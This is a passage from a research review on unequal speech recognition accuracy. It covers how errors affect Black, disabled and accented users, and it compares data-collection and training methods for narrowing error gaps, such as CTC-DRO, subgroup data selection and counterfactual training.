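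They recruited 54 Black and 54 White frequent users of voice technology through Craigslist in five US cities. Each participant gave commands to an assistant over Zoom. The assistant was actually a researcher playing synthetic replies from a script, so the errors didn't depend on how anyone spoke. The researchers randomly assigned each participant an assistant that got either one or five of its 14 replies wrong (7.1% or 35.7%). The worse version played Adele's "Hello" instead of Lionel Richie's, for example, and set a timer for 13 seconds instead of 30.

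Afterwards, participants rated the assistant and completed standard questionnaires about their emotions, self-consciousness, self-esteem and feelings about their social groups. Black participants with the error-prone assistant were more self-conscious than those with the better one, and reported fewer positive emotions, lower self-esteem and less regard for their social groups. Errors also lowered White participants' self-esteem, but by less, and otherwise had little effect on them. The researchers had also predicted more negative emotions among Black participants, especially anxiety, but they don't list this among their main findings.

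Black participants rated the better assistant 5.30 on average and the error-prone one 4.46. White participants rated them 4.77 and 5.06, a difference that was not statistically significant. White participants' higher rating for the error-prone assistant is probably due to chance, since there is no obvious reason to prefer it. With about 27 people per group, chance can evidently shift an average by a few tenths of a point.

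People who already feel bad about how they speak may notice and remember more errors, so diaries may make errors look more harmful than they are. In the experiment, researchers assigned the error-prone assistant at random, so the differences among Black participants are good evidence that errors caused the harm. But researchers can't assign race, so the experiment doesn't establish why Black and White participants reacted differently. Wenzel and colleagues think the errors reminded Black participants of stereotypes and past slights. Black participants may also have had more trouble with real assistants and been less willing to excuse another failure.

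The experiment may exaggerate how often real assistants fail. The researchers based the higher error rate on the 2020 audit's figure of 35%, which was the share of words that recognizers got wrong in interviews. The share of commands that fail can be very different, as it was for people with a severe stutter in Apple's study. The experiment also measured feelings only right after a single session, so it can't show whether the effects last.

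Still, if the same errors hurt some users more than others, companies would not make the harm equal by giving every group the same error rate.

### How users change their speech

Linguists call adjusting one's speech to a listener "accommodation". Of the 30 people in the diary study, 28 said they did this for voice technology, and most disliked doing so. Fifteen of the 28 agreed that they had to because the technology doesn't understand people from their racial group, while eight strongly disagreed.

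Accommodation doesn't necessarily mean giving up a dialect. Mengesha and colleagues cite research in which speakers responded to a recognition error by lengthening their vowels, a change that is not a feature of any regional dialect. AIP Publishing describes an experiment with 19 Black adults who had experienced problems with voice technology. They spoke more slowly and varied their pitch less when they imagined talking to an assistant rather than a person, as anyone might for a listener who is hard of hearing.

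However, some users seem to change dialect. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, analyzed responses collected between 2023 and 2025 from 215 people, mainly African Americans in Atlanta, Black and French Creole speakers on the Gulf Coast, Caribbean and Hispanic speakers in Miami Beach, and Native Americans in Tucson. One person on the Gulf Coast said of Siri, "I put on my white voice when I use it." When a system failed, 83% of respondents repeated themselves and 27% imitated the assistant's way of speaking. Outside Atlanta, where the questionnaire was less detailed, 73% spoke louder and 71% slowed down.

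Several people blamed themselves even though they knew that the technology was at fault. A Navajo speaker in Tucson described always wondering what they were doing wrong, and someone in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." Of the respondents, 27% said that voice technology made them self-conscious about their speech, which fits the experiment's results. But the survey had no comparison group of mainstream English speakers, who also raise their voices when talking to their phones. The respondents also weren't typical of their communities, since the researchers recruited partly at universities and a conference of Black engineers.

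### Errors that affect feedback on someone's work

Recognition errors can also harm people who never see the transcript. In *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria*, Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied software that assesses mathematics tutors in low-income US schools. Whisper transcribes a tutoring session, and a classifier counts "talk moves", useful teaching techniques such as asking a student to explain an answer. Coaches use the counts to help tutors improve.

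The researchers compared 7,292 utterances from 13 Black and 13 White tutors. Whisper's word error rate was 44% for the Black tutors and 32% for the White tutors. The table shows the percentage of utterances in which experts or the classifier found a talk move.

| Method | Black tutors | White tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Expert coders | 27.1% | 23.3% |
| Classifier with human transcripts | 25.5% | 22.2% |
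| Classifier with Whisper transcripts | 20.2% | 19.8% |

The software counted 25% fewer talk moves than the experts did for Black tutors and 15% fewer for White tutors. An audit of only the software's final scores would have missed this difference, because the software found talk moves about equally often in both groups, which roughly satisfies demographic parity.

With so few tutors, the difference in the experts' counts was not statistically significant, so Black tutors in general may not use more talk moves. The evidence that Whisper's errors affected the classifier is stronger. When the classifier used Whisper's transcripts, its F1 score fell from 0.66 to 0.51 for Black tutors and from 0.64 to 0.54 for White tutors. Training Whisper further on equal amounts of speech from both groups raised the score for Black tutors to 0.58 and left the score for White tutors unchanged.

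Ezema and colleagues didn't measure how tutors felt about the software. The quotation in their title comes from a Black teacher explaining why Black teachers leave the profession. The immediate harm was probably limited, because only the coaches saw the counts and they didn't use them to evaluate tutors. A school could do much more harm by using similar counts to decide whom to rehire.

### Second-language speakers, older adults and people with speech disabilities

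There is less research on other groups. For *Designing for Harm Reduction*, Wenzel and Kaufman (2024) held interviews and design sessions with 16 multicultural users. They suggest that after a misunderstanding, an assistant should take the blame, show cultural sensitivity and occasionally affirm the user's identity.

Some experimental evidence supports having the assistant take the blame for errors. Wenzel and colleagues cite a study in which users responded better when an assistant said it seemed to have made a mistake than when it said, "Sorry, I didn't get that." About a fifth of the participants spoke English as a second language, but the study didn't examine differences by race. Affirming a user's identity seems riskier, because an assistant that infers identity from a voice will sometimes be wrong.

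For *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2026) put Amazon Echo Dots in the homes of 15 people aged 66 to 94 for a month. They recorded 2,552 exchanges and the ten seconds after each one. The recordings capture how people react to an error, whereas a questionnaire would depend on their memory of it. The study had no younger participants, so it can't show whether age caused the errors.

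The evidence on speech disabilities includes Apple's survey of people who stutter. Like most of the research on users, it took place in the United States. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarized a review of 117 papers on ethical concerns about voice assistants. In 94% of the papers that recruited participants, all or most of the participants came from Europe and North America.

Most of these studies also concern older kinds of assistants. The assistant in the 2023 experiment often said that it hadn't understood. A speech language model that mishears a question is more likely to answer the misheard version. Users might feel less slighted by that, but they could also be misled more often, and the experiment can't show which effect matters more.

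### Does poor service lead to missing data?

Unequal service may perpetuate itself. People whom an assistant often misunderstands may use it less. If the company trains its recognizer on customers' recordings, it then gets less speech from these people, so the next version improves less for them and they have even less reason to use it. For example, if a group makes up 10% of customers but its members each make half as many requests as other customers, the group would supply only 5.3% of the recordings.

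No published study seems to have measured this whole loop. There is good evidence that recognizers work worse for some groups and that training on more of their speech helps, but weaker evidence that poor service reduces use. Liang and Wassink report that 49.8% of their respondents, including 20 of the 25 in Tucson, stopped using the technology, which they describe as complete discontinuation. But the questionnaire listed "stop using technology" among ways of coping when a system fails, and all the respondents said they regularly used voice technology. Many who chose that answer probably meant that they gave up on a particular request or product.

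The diary study and the 2023 experiment also recruited only current users. This excluded people who had abandoned voice technology altogether, the group that matters most for this question.

Changes in how people speak to a device may leave larger gaps in the data than reduced use does. Someone who repeats a failed request three times supplies more recordings, but of slow, loud or "white voice" speech. A company could have many recordings from Black customers but few of their everyday speech. This is conjecture, but a company that only counted speakers by group would not notice the problem.

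Companies are in the best position to test the loop. They could give a better recognizer to randomly chosen customers in a poorly served group and see whether those customers used the assistant more. They would also need to track how much of the group's speech entered the training data for later versions, and whether the error rate for that group then fell.

Companies could also ask people for recordings instead of relying on customers' use of a product. In Liang and Wassink's survey, 75.5% of respondents were willing to provide voice samples and 6.6% refused. One willing participant in Atlanta, who had felt "embarrassed, sad, and defeated" after recognition errors, expected to be paid.

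## Trials of mitigation through data

The most direct response to a gap in error rates between groups is to train the recognizer on more speech from the groups with higher error rates. Developers can record people from those groups, search for their speech in existing data, change how often each group appears in training, or alter the voices in existing recordings. A useful trial of any of these methods reports the error rate for every group as well as the gap.

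### New recordings of atypical speech

Between 2008 and 2023, the lowest speech recognition error rates fell by a factor of five for people without dysarthria but only by a factor of three for people with it. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) names scarce data as a main cause of the slower improvement. In those years, the largest public English collection suitable for repeatable experiments held 22 hours of speech from 16 people.

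The Speech Accessibility Project, based at the University of Illinois, has since recorded far more. For a competition in 2025, it supplied about 415 hours of speech from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, cerebral palsy, a past stroke or ALS, a disease that gradually paralyzes the muscles. Teams trained recognizers on part of this speech. The organizers tested the recognizers on speech from other people, using only sentences that did not appear in the training data.

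Without further training, Whisper large-v2 had a word error rate of 17.8%. Of the 22 teams, 12 did better, and the winner reached 8.1%. The winner started from a different recognizer, Nvidia's Parakeet, so its lower error rate can't be attributed to the recordings alone. Results from teams that started from Whisper better indicate what the recordings contributed. One team reduced large-v2's rate from 17.8% to 10.5%, and another reduced large-v3's from 22.8% to 10.0%, but both also made other changes, such as splitting long recordings or removing hallucinated text.

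It is less clear who benefited from the competition. People with Parkinson's disease supplied 73% of the training speech. The five best entries had an average WER of 10.1% for speakers with Parkinson's disease, compared with 17.1% for Whisper, and 7.4% for speakers with ALS, compared with 16.9%. The test included too few people with the other three conditions to give separate results. Even among speakers with Parkinson's disease, the winner's WER averaged 9.6% with a standard deviation of 14 points, so it must still have transcribed some of them badly. Zheng and colleagues also give no results for speakers without a disability, for whom accuracy might have fallen.

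A second competition followed in 2026. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) describes an entry that got 7.8% of characters wrong, compared with 15.3% for the organizers' baseline. Errors fell more when the training data included the test sentence than when it included the speaker. A trial that reuses sentences from the training data can therefore overstate how well a recognizer would work for people dictating their own words.

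The recordings may also help people outside the project. Rachid Riad, whose French company Callyope competed in 2025, told the Speech Accessibility Project (2025) that the project's recordings improved recognition of the company's own recordings in several languages and conditions.

Google's Project Euphonia has a larger collection, with 1.2 million recordings of disordered speech by 2024. People had reviewed the transcripts of 350,000 of them, according to Jiang, Tobin and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from curating a trustworthy, well-annotated, and useful dataset*. *Speech Recognition With LLMs Adapted to Disordered Speech Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used Euphonia recordings to test whether improving recognition for these speakers worsens it for others. When trained only on audiobooks or only on disordered speech, a recognizer built on a small language model did very poorly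 on the other. Training on a mixture of 30% Euphonia recordings and 70% audiobooks significantly improved recognition of disordered speech, with little loss on audiobooks. This is encouraging for companies that want one recognizer for all customers, although audiobooks are easier to recognize than most customers' speech.

Developers can also train a recognizer for one person, which can't make it worse for anyone else. In Euphonia's research, this substantially reduced WER for dysarthric and accented speech, according to *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026). Google has published an app for recording phrases, along with software for adapting an open model to the speaker. The system in the 2026 paper goes further by running both training and recognition on the user's own hardware, so the recordings never leave it. But the user has to make the recordings,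 and speaking for long can tire people with dysarthria.

### African American English, newly recorded

In 2023, Google and Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, DC, announced a joint project to collect recordings of African American English. Google already had recordings from its products, but Heldreth (2023) writes in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* that these rarely contain natural African American English, because Black users adjust how they talk to a device.

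The Howard team held events in several cities, where local Black panelists discussed Black culture and AI, and the audience could ask about data privacy. The team then invited people to record themselves over three weeks. The resulting dataset has more than 600 hours of speech from 32 states. Howard University gives no error rates from a recognizer trained on this data, so the dataset's benefit to Black users remains unproven.

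### African American English, found in existing recordings

Google had earlier tried a cheaper approach. In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification*, Garg, Huo and colleagues (2023) searched a large store of untranscribed voice queries for African American English. They trained a classifier on about 43 hours of African American English from interviews and YouTube, along with recordings of other American English. They then took queries from the South and the 70 largest metropolitan areas and kept those the classifier scored highly, about 8.4 million. A large recognizer transcribed these queries, and the researchers used the transcribed queries to further train a smaller recognizer.

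| Queries added | WER, mainstream English | WER, African American English | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 6.5% | 25.0% |
| Metropolitan areas | 5.4% | 6.3% | 16.7% |
| South | 5.5% | 6.1% | 10.9% |
| Both | 5.2% | 6.0% | 15.4% |

Adding both sets of queries lowered the WER for African American English and left it unchanged for mainstream English. Adding only the Southern queries produced the smallest relative gap, which Garg and colleagues treat as evidence that careful selection matters more than quantity. But both groups had higher error rates with the Southern queries alone than with the two sets combined, so a company that chose the version with the smallest gap would give both groups a less accurate recognizer.

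The improvement was also modest, at one word in 200 for speakers of African American English. The transcripts may have limited it, because the smaller recognizer could not learn words that the larger one had transcribed incorrectly. On short phrases that occurred in both kinds of speech, WER fell from 2.1% to 1.8% for African American English and rose from 1.2% to 1.3% for other speech. Since the words were the same, the recognizer had probably become better at handling African American English pronunciation.

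Garg and colleagues selected their test recordings with the same classifier, so the test left out speakers whose dialect the classifier missed. In one set of 100 hand-labeled queries, the classifier found 94.7% of the queries in African American English, but in another set of 200 it found only 37.1%. It presumably also missed speakers who had switched to more mainstream speech for the device. Heldreth acknowledges that such switching leaves classifiers with too little data to solve the problem, which is why Google turned to Howard.

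### Choosing recordings for the worst-served subgroups

Searching for a dialect requires knowing in advance which group needs help. Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Data Acquisition For End-to-End Speech Model Improvement*, let the model's own errors determine what to look for. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on labeled recordings, and describe each recording by the speaker's age and gender and by features such as length, pauses and speaking rate.
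2. List every combination of descriptions that is common enough to measure reliably, for example men aged 41 to 65 who speak fast.
3. Calculate how far the model's accuracy for each of these subgroups falls below its overall accuracy.
4. Remove near-duplicates. If accuracy is 39 points below average for young women and 41 points below for long recordings of young women, keep only the broader subgroup.
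5. Acquire new recordings that match the few worst subgroups, add them to the training data and train again.

One trial used software that identifies what a speaker is requesting. Adding 226 selected recordings raised accuracy from 91.6% to 96.6%, while adding all 4,606 available recordings raised it only to 93.4%. Accuracy for the worst subgroup had been 70 percentage points below the overall figure. Adding the selected recordings reduced this gap to 41 points, and adding all available recordings reduced it to 53.

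A company often doesn't know the age or gender of the people in new recordings. To get around this, Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues trained a second model to predict which recordings belong to a poorly served subgroup, as described in *Privacy Preserving Data Selection for Bias Mitigation in Speech Models* (2025). The model uses the speech recognizer's uncertainty, its internal vectors, and features such as pauses and background noise. The researchers needed demographic labels to train this model, but not for the recordings it was later used on. They tested it with a small version of Whisper and a collection of audiobooks.

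| Recordings added | Overall WER | WER, two worst subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.05% | 25.91% |
| 6,912 at random | 7.96% | 25.02% |
| 6,912 selected | 7.25% | 12.33% |
| All 20,803 | 6.31% | 17.46% |

Adding only selected recordings helped the worst subgroups more than adding all of them, presumably because the other recordings diluted the ones these subgroups needed, but the average speaker benefited more from all the data. This conflict nearly disappeared when the researchers targeted five subgroups instead of two. With 12,026 selected recordings, overall WER was 6.32%, almost the same as with all the data, and WER in the five worst subgroups was 9.3% instead of 12.2%.

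It is less clear whether the method would narrow racial or accent gaps. The subgroups with the worst results in the audiobooks mainly involved fast speech, short recordings and many pauses. Two of the five worst were defined partly by being female, and none by race or accent. Koudounas and colleagues also warn that the method may overlook a group that barely appears in the original data. For such a group, a company may have to record people itself, as Howard did.

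### Rebalancing

Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all the training recordings. If group A supplies 900 recordings and group B supplies 100, group B has only a tenth of the weight in that average.

| Recognizer | Error rate, A | Error rate, B | Average, 900 A and 100 B | Average, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 20% | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| Y | 7% | 10% | 7.3% | 8.5% |

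With the original mix of groups A and B, X has the lower average error, so training favors it. With equal numbers from each group, training favors Y, which makes half as many errors as X for group B but two more per hundred words for group A.

Undersampling makes the numbers equal by discarding 800 of group A's recordings. That leaves only 200 recordings across both groups, so both could end up with more errors than the table suggests. Oversampling uses each of group B's recordings nine times. It discards nothing but adds no new voices or sentences, and the recognizer may learn the peculiarities of those 100 recordings. Amazon avoided this problem by adding different recordings from its poorly served ZIP codes, though errors still rose slightly elsewhere.

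In their survey of fairness research, Lin and colleagues report that rebalancing often narrows gaps by gender, age and accent. They also describe a related method by Hsieh and Wu (2024), who trained a recognizer on typical speech and then on dysarthric speech, starting with the most intelligible speakers and ending with the least. The later stages made recognition worse for the more intelligible speakers. In a follow-up, Hsieh and Wu kept a copy of the recognizer from every stage and combined the copies' outputs, which spread the improvement more evenly.

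Balanced training data doesn't guarantee equal results across groups. *Balanced Fine-Tuning Is Not Enough* trained speech foundation models further on balanced data, including recordings from Fair-Speech, and still found sharp differences between groups. However, the models predicted a speaker's gender, ethnicity or economic class, so the result may not apply to transcription. The experiments on encoders are more relevant to dictation, and group differences persisted after further training in those too.

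### Altered and synthetic voices

When a dataset has few recordings of a group, developers can make more by altering other people's speech. As Lin and colleagues describe, Fucci and others (2023) had too few recordings of women, so they shifted the pitch and formants of some recordings to make the speaker sound like the other gender. Formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth, tend to be higher in women because women's vocal tracts are usually shorter. Training with the additional female-sounding voices lowered WER for women.

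Accents are harder to imitate than pitch because they change individual vowels and consonants as well as rhythm. Klumpp and others (2023) converted native American speech into seven non-native accents while keeping each speaker's voice. Recognition improved only for the accents they had imitated. With a self-supervised model that had learned from native speech, WER rose for some accents. A company that used this method for Indian and Spanish accents could not assume that it would help Vietnamese speakers, and it might make recognition worse for them.

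Zhang and others (2022) took real non-native Dutch speech and changed the voice but kept the accent. This gave the recognizer more voices with a genuine accent to train on and reduced its bias against non-native speakers. The method seems safer than generating an accent artificially, but it requires some recordings from the group.

Lin and colleagues cite a more recent study, by Li and others in 2025, that used voice conversion to imitate dysarthria, a speech disorder, in languages for which no clinical recordings existed. If such speech is realistic enough, it could help people whom the large English-language projects don't reach. But Lin and colleagues warn that synthetic speech can contain artifacts that real members of a group don't produce, and a recognizer may learn those instead. Conversion software meant to change only accent or gender can also change rhythm and speed.

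Simple changes to existing recordings may work as well as new recordings. *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Speech Models* (Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on audiobooks. One version used newly acquired recordings for the worst subgroups, and another used those subgroups' existing recordings with changed speed or pitch, or with added noise or echo. Overall WER was 5.8% with the altered recordings and 6.3% with the new ones. In both cases, the worst subgroup's WER was about nine points higher than the overall rate.

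The comparison has a flaw, though. According to the paper, both versions targeted two subgroups, but its results for new recordings nearly match results the same researchers published elsewhere for five subgroups. If the new recordings did target five, they had an advantage and still did no better. However, audiobook readers speak clearly, and changing the speed or pitch of their speech can't add dialect words or grammar missing from the recordings.

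### Consent and community control

Collecting a minority's speech can be extractive because the company gets a better product, while the speakers may get no payment, no say in how it uses their voices and no assurance that the product will work for them. Heldreth quotes David Green, a Howard expert on African American English, as saying that people don't always want to share their speech because it belongs to a particular community. Heldreth also writes that companies used to collect such speech through outside vendors who often knew little about the culture.

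Searching existing recordings is especially open to this objection. Garg and colleagues used anonymized queries, but they don't report asking anyone for permission to sort their voices by dialect. The privacy-preserving method of Koudounas and colleagues spares people from disclosing their age or gender, but a company could still use their recordings without telling them. Someone who agreed to be recorded has also not necessarily agreed to let a company alter their voice to change their apparent gender or accent. Lin and colleagues give this problem as one reason for researchers' growing interest in fully synthetic voices.

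One response is to let communities run the data collection. The transcripts in NaijaVoices, a dataset of Nigerian languages, follow native speakers' own conventions. Common Voice volunteers both make and check the recordings, but this gives them less control than ownership would. Howard owns its dataset and decides who else may use it.

| Collection | Who controls it | Who can use the recordings |
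|---|---|---|
| Speech Accessibility Project | University of Illinois | Applicants who sign a data agreement |
| Project Euphonia | Google | Google's researchers |
| Howard's African American English dataset | Howard University | Researchers at historically Black colleges and universities, and Google |

According to the Speech Accessibility Project's *SAPC2 website*, approval typically takes two to four weeks. Howard will consider requests from other institutions later and intends to favor those whose work fits its values. Limiting access protects contributors, but it prevents most outside researchers from checking the data and small companies from using it to improve their products. Google, which funded the work, can already use the recordings commercially, so for now Black customers' chances of benefiting depend heavily on what Google does with them.

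Community control might also produce better data, although the evidence is indirect. Transcribers, like all listeners, best understand accents close to their own (Prinos, Patwari and Power, 2024, *Speaking of accent*). Lin and colleagues conclude that community-led work reduces errors with dialect grammar and with people who switch languages. The comparison of four transcripts of African American English doesn't settle the question, because it compared linguists with professional transcribers, not community members with outsiders. Prinos and colleagues examined 22 papers on accents from 2022 and found almost no discussion of how familiar listeners were with the accents they heard.

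For a direct test, researchers could have community members and an ordinary vendor transcribe the same recordings, then train the same recognizer on each set of transcripts. They could also check whether people speak more naturally for a collector they trust, by counting dialect features in Howard's recordings and in Google's voice queries. Favorable results would strengthen the case for paying for community-led collection, which Lin and colleagues describe as expensive and hard to extend beyond individual communities.

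## Trials of mitigation through training and adaptation

Collecting speech is slow and expensive, so developers also try to get more from the recordings they have. They can change the training objective, remove information about the speaker's group, add a few parameters for particular speakers, or adjust the system while someone is using it.

### Why ordinary training neglects small groups

Training lowers a recognizer's loss, a number that is high when the recognizer gives the correct transcript a low probability. Because ordinary training minimizes the average loss, small groups have little influence, which Kim, Chae and colleagues (2023) blame for severe performance gaps between dysarthric and other speakers. Suppose group A supplies 90% of the recordings and group B supplies 10%, and training could produce any of three invented recognizers:

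| Recognizer | Loss, A | Loss, B | Average | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Q | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| R | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

Ordinary training selects P. Worst-group training, which minimizes the highest loss of any group, selects Q, which halves group B's loss and raises the average loss only from 0.14 to 0.16. A developer who cared only about the gap between the groups would choose R, although both groups would have lower losses with Q.

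The choice between P and Q is harder. If these losses were word error rates (WERs), P would get half of group B's words wrong, which makes dictation useless. Q's 25% might be tolerable for simple commands, but nine in ten customers would get 50% more errors than under P. The conflict arises because everyone shares one set of parameters, so separate parameters for each group could avoid it.

Balancing the training data would also lead to Q in this example. Unlike balancing, worst-group training responds to the losses, so it also helps a group that has plenty of recordings but is hard to recognize.

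### Worst-group training and CTC-DRO

The usual method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), gives each group a weight and updates it repeatedly during training:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(η × loss)

The constant η sets how fast the weights change, and the algorithm rescales them to add up to 1. Groups with a high loss get more weight, so the recognizer learns more from their recordings.

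This works only if a higher loss means worse recognition. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a higher loss often doesn't mean this in recognizers trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which maps slices of sound directly to characters. The model computes the probability of a transcript by multiplying one probability per slice, so longer recordings tend to have a higher loss even when recognition is good. In one comparison, Spanish had many long recordings, and group DRO gave it a large weight although it was among the best-recognized languages.

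Some groups also have a loss that training can't reduce further, and their weight keeps growing. If two groups' losses stay at 2 and 1 and η is 0.1, the first group has more than 99% of the weight after 50 updates, so the recognizer learns almost nothing from the second.

CTC-DRO makes two changes. It compares groups on batches with about the same total length of audio, and it divides each loss by the group's current weight plus a constant, α:

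new weight ∝ old weight × exp(η × loss / (old weight + α))

A group that already has a large weight now gains less weight. The weights stop changing when loss / (weight + α) is the same for every group. With losses of 2 and 1 and an α of 0.1, they settle at 0.7 and 0.3, so the recognizer keeps learning from both groups.

Bartelds and colleagues tested the method on XLS-R and MMS, two multilingual self-supervised models, using sets of six languages with different amounts of training speech. CTC-DRO lowered the character error rate of the language with the highest error rate in all 14 settings. The largest improvement was for Cantonese, from 97.2% to 51.4% with XLS-R, and the smallest was for Khmer, from 33.2% to 32.2%. Plain group DRO raised the highest error rate in seven settings and the average error rate in all 14.

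The average error also fell with CTC-DRO in 13 settings, but that average includes the worst-served language, so it can fall even when the error rises for the other languages. In one set, the error rate for Japanese with MMS fell from 90.0% to 57.5% and the average fell from 26.0% to 24.3%, so the average for the other five languages must have risen from 13.2% to 17.7%. The same calculation for seven other settings gives much smaller increases, of 0 to 1.3 points.

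The groups in this study were languages rather than accents or races, and the gaps between them were far larger than those between most groups of English speakers. An error rate of 51.4% is still too high for dictation. The study shows that worst-group training can work for speech recognition, but it does not show how much the training would help groups such as Black users of an English voice assistant.

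### A combined objective for 26 accents

Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, tried worst-group training on accents. They used 40 hours of conversations in 26 varieties of English to train adapters for Whisper and for SeamlessM4T, Meta's multilingual speech and translation model. Their combined objective consisted of the ordinary average loss, the worst group's loss, a term that discouraged overconfident predictions, and a term that rewarded patterns that hold under different conditions.

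The table compares the combined objective with ordinary fine-tuning on the same speech. Each accent counts equally in the average, and the gap is the difference between the best- and worst-served accents.

| Model | Average WER, ordinary | Average WER, combined | Gap, ordinary | Gap, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 48.9% | 41.0% | 54.1 points | 57.8 points |
| Whisper base | 38.7% | 33.7% | 47.9 points | 59.8 points |
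| Whisper small | 32.9% | 30.3% | 39.4 points | 45.1 points |
| Whisper medium | 31.8% | 28.2% | 47.6 points | 35.3 points |
| Whisper large | 26.7% | 24.1% | 30.1 points | 30.8 points |
| SeamlessM4T medium | 40.5% | 29.0% | 50.8 points | 29.0 points |
| SeamlessM4T large | 29.4% | 27.1% | 43.3 points | 37.6 points |

The combined objective lowered the average WER in all seven models but narrowed the gap in only three. The gap can widen even when the worst-served speakers' error rate falls, if the best-served group's falls further. Swain and colleagues report that the combined objective improved Whisper's recognition of every accent.

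The paper concludes that the combination outperforms its parts, but this is true only of Whisper. In SeamlessM4T large, the overconfidence penalty alone gave a lower average error rate (26.3%) and a smaller gap (28.5 points) than the combination. Group DRO alone raised the average error rate in every size of Whisper, though it lowered it in both versions of SeamlessM4T. *On Mitigating Performance Disparities in Multilingual Speech Recognition* (Swain, Zee and Søgaard, 2024), an earlier study of gender gaps, also found that group DRO reduced accuracy and made results only slightly more equal.

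Ordinary fine-tuning did far more than any of these refinements. Fine-tuning on similar conversations cut Whisper large's average WER from 58.3% to 26.7% and the gap from 114 points to 30.1. A gap above 100 points means that the transcripts for at least one accent contained many inserted words, which fits Whisper's tendency to get stuck repeating text. A developer would probably benefit more from training on a varied set of accents than from a special training objective.

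The gaps are also uncertain. Forty hours divided among 26 accents averages about an hour and a half each, and a single conversation lasts 20 to 60 minutes, so a few people can determine an accent's result. The WERs for Romanian and Italian accents differed by nearly 20 points, though the two languages are closely related. This difference may be due more to the individual speakers than to their accents.

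### Removing information about the group

Another approach tries to remove information about the speaker's group from an encoder's vectors. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict the group from those vectors. Gradient reversal flips the sign of that network's gradients before they reach the encoder, so the encoder learns to make the group harder to predict. Researchers have also tried adversarial training on emotion classifiers.

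Contrastive training moves the vectors of matching pairs of recordings closer together and pushes those of other pairs apart. *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Accented Speech Recognition* (2021), for example, used this method to try to represent the same characters similarly regardless of accent.

In *FairASR*, Kim, Yu and colleagues (2025) combined the two methods. They trained a small recognizer on Fair-Speech to match each recording with a partly blanked-out copy of itself. A second contrastive term, with its gradient reversed, trained it not to cluster recordings from the same demographic group. They then trained the recognizer to transcribe. The table shows the results with and without the second term. The relative gap is the difference between the highest and lowest WERs, divided by the highest.

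| Characteristic | Worst-served group | Its WER, without | Its WER, with | Relative gap, without | Relative gap, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 31 to 45 | 7.5% | 8.1% | 32.4% | 31.4% |
| Gender | Men | 8.0% | 8.5% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Ethnicity | Black | 8.9% | 9.5% | 53.3% | 48.9% |
| Socioeconomic background | Medium | 7.2% | 7.6% | 19.7% | 15.4% |
| First language | English | 6.8% | 7.2% | 16.7% | 12.2% |

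Every relative gap narrowed, but error rates rose for every worst-served group. In percentage points, the gaps for age and gender widened slightly. Kim and colleagues also compare their recognizer with Whisper large-v2, which had a larger relative gap by ethnicity (61.1%) but was at least as accurate for every ethnic group. Both recognizers had a WER of 9.52% for Black speakers, and Whisper's was lower for all other groups.

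Projection is a simpler method that needs no retraining. A researcher finds the directions in an encoder's vector space that distinguish accents and subtracts the part of each vector that lies along them. Parekh (2026), in *ACES*, tested this on a version of Wav2Vec2 with 700 recordings, 100 for each of seven accents. Eight directions in the third layer were enough to identify the accent with 96.3% accuracy. Parekh then halved the component along these directions:

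new vector = old vector − 0.5 × (component along the accent directions)

Average WER rose from 32.7% to 33.0%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served accents rose from 21.3 to 21.7 points. WER increased most for Welsh speakers (0.7 points) and Malaysian speakers (0.6 points), and barely changed for American speakers.

Parekh's explanation is that the same directions distinguish accents and speech sounds. Swain and colleagues mention that speakers of Indian English often replace "z" with "s". A direction that separates "z" from "s" therefore helps identify the accent, and shrinking it brings "zip" and "sip" closer together for everyone. Recognition would worsen most for speakers whose words the recognizer could barely tell apart before.

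The changes are small enough to be chance, so the experiment is better evidence that projection didn't help than that it did harm. Parekh also didn't control for recording conditions, so some of the "accent" directions may reflect differences between microphones. But the overlap is plausible. Lin and colleagues point out that speech carries words, accent and identity in the same sound, whereas a developer can delete a gendered word from a text or crop a face out of a picture.

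Such methods can work despite the overlap. The adapter that Shamsaie and Modarressi trained to separate voice from meaning lowered WER for every accent they tested. Unlike deleting a direction, retraining lets a model represent the words in another way.

### Counterfactual training

Counterfactual training targets the transcript instead of the vectors. The developer uses voice conversion to make a copy of each recording that sounds like a speaker from another group, then penalizes the recognizer if the copy changes its output. In simplified form:

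total loss = loss on the original + loss on the copy + λ × (difference between the outputs)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The recognizer can still register the speaker's accent, as long as the accent doesn't affect the transcript. The first two terms are essential because a recognizer that transcribed both recordings equally badly would incur no penalty.

Sarı and others introduced this method for speech recognition in 2021. According to *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022), they used audiobooks and interviews with speakers of African American English, and compared three measures of the difference: the overall loss, the probabilities of all possible characters, and the probabilities of the correct characters. Swain and colleagues credit the method with making character error rates vary less across groups. As with other methods that rely on converted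 voices, flaws in the conversion also affect it.

ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) ran a more recent experiment with converted voices, using Whisper-small. In *Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn't a One-Size-Fits-All*, they copied each Fair-Speech recording into the voice of someone of the other gender. They then used contrastive training to make the vectors of the two versions more similar and those of different sentences less similar. They compared this with simpler methods and also tested each recognizer on other speech, including the EdAcc conversations that Swain and colleagues used and CognoSpeak's clinical interviews with people with and without dementia.

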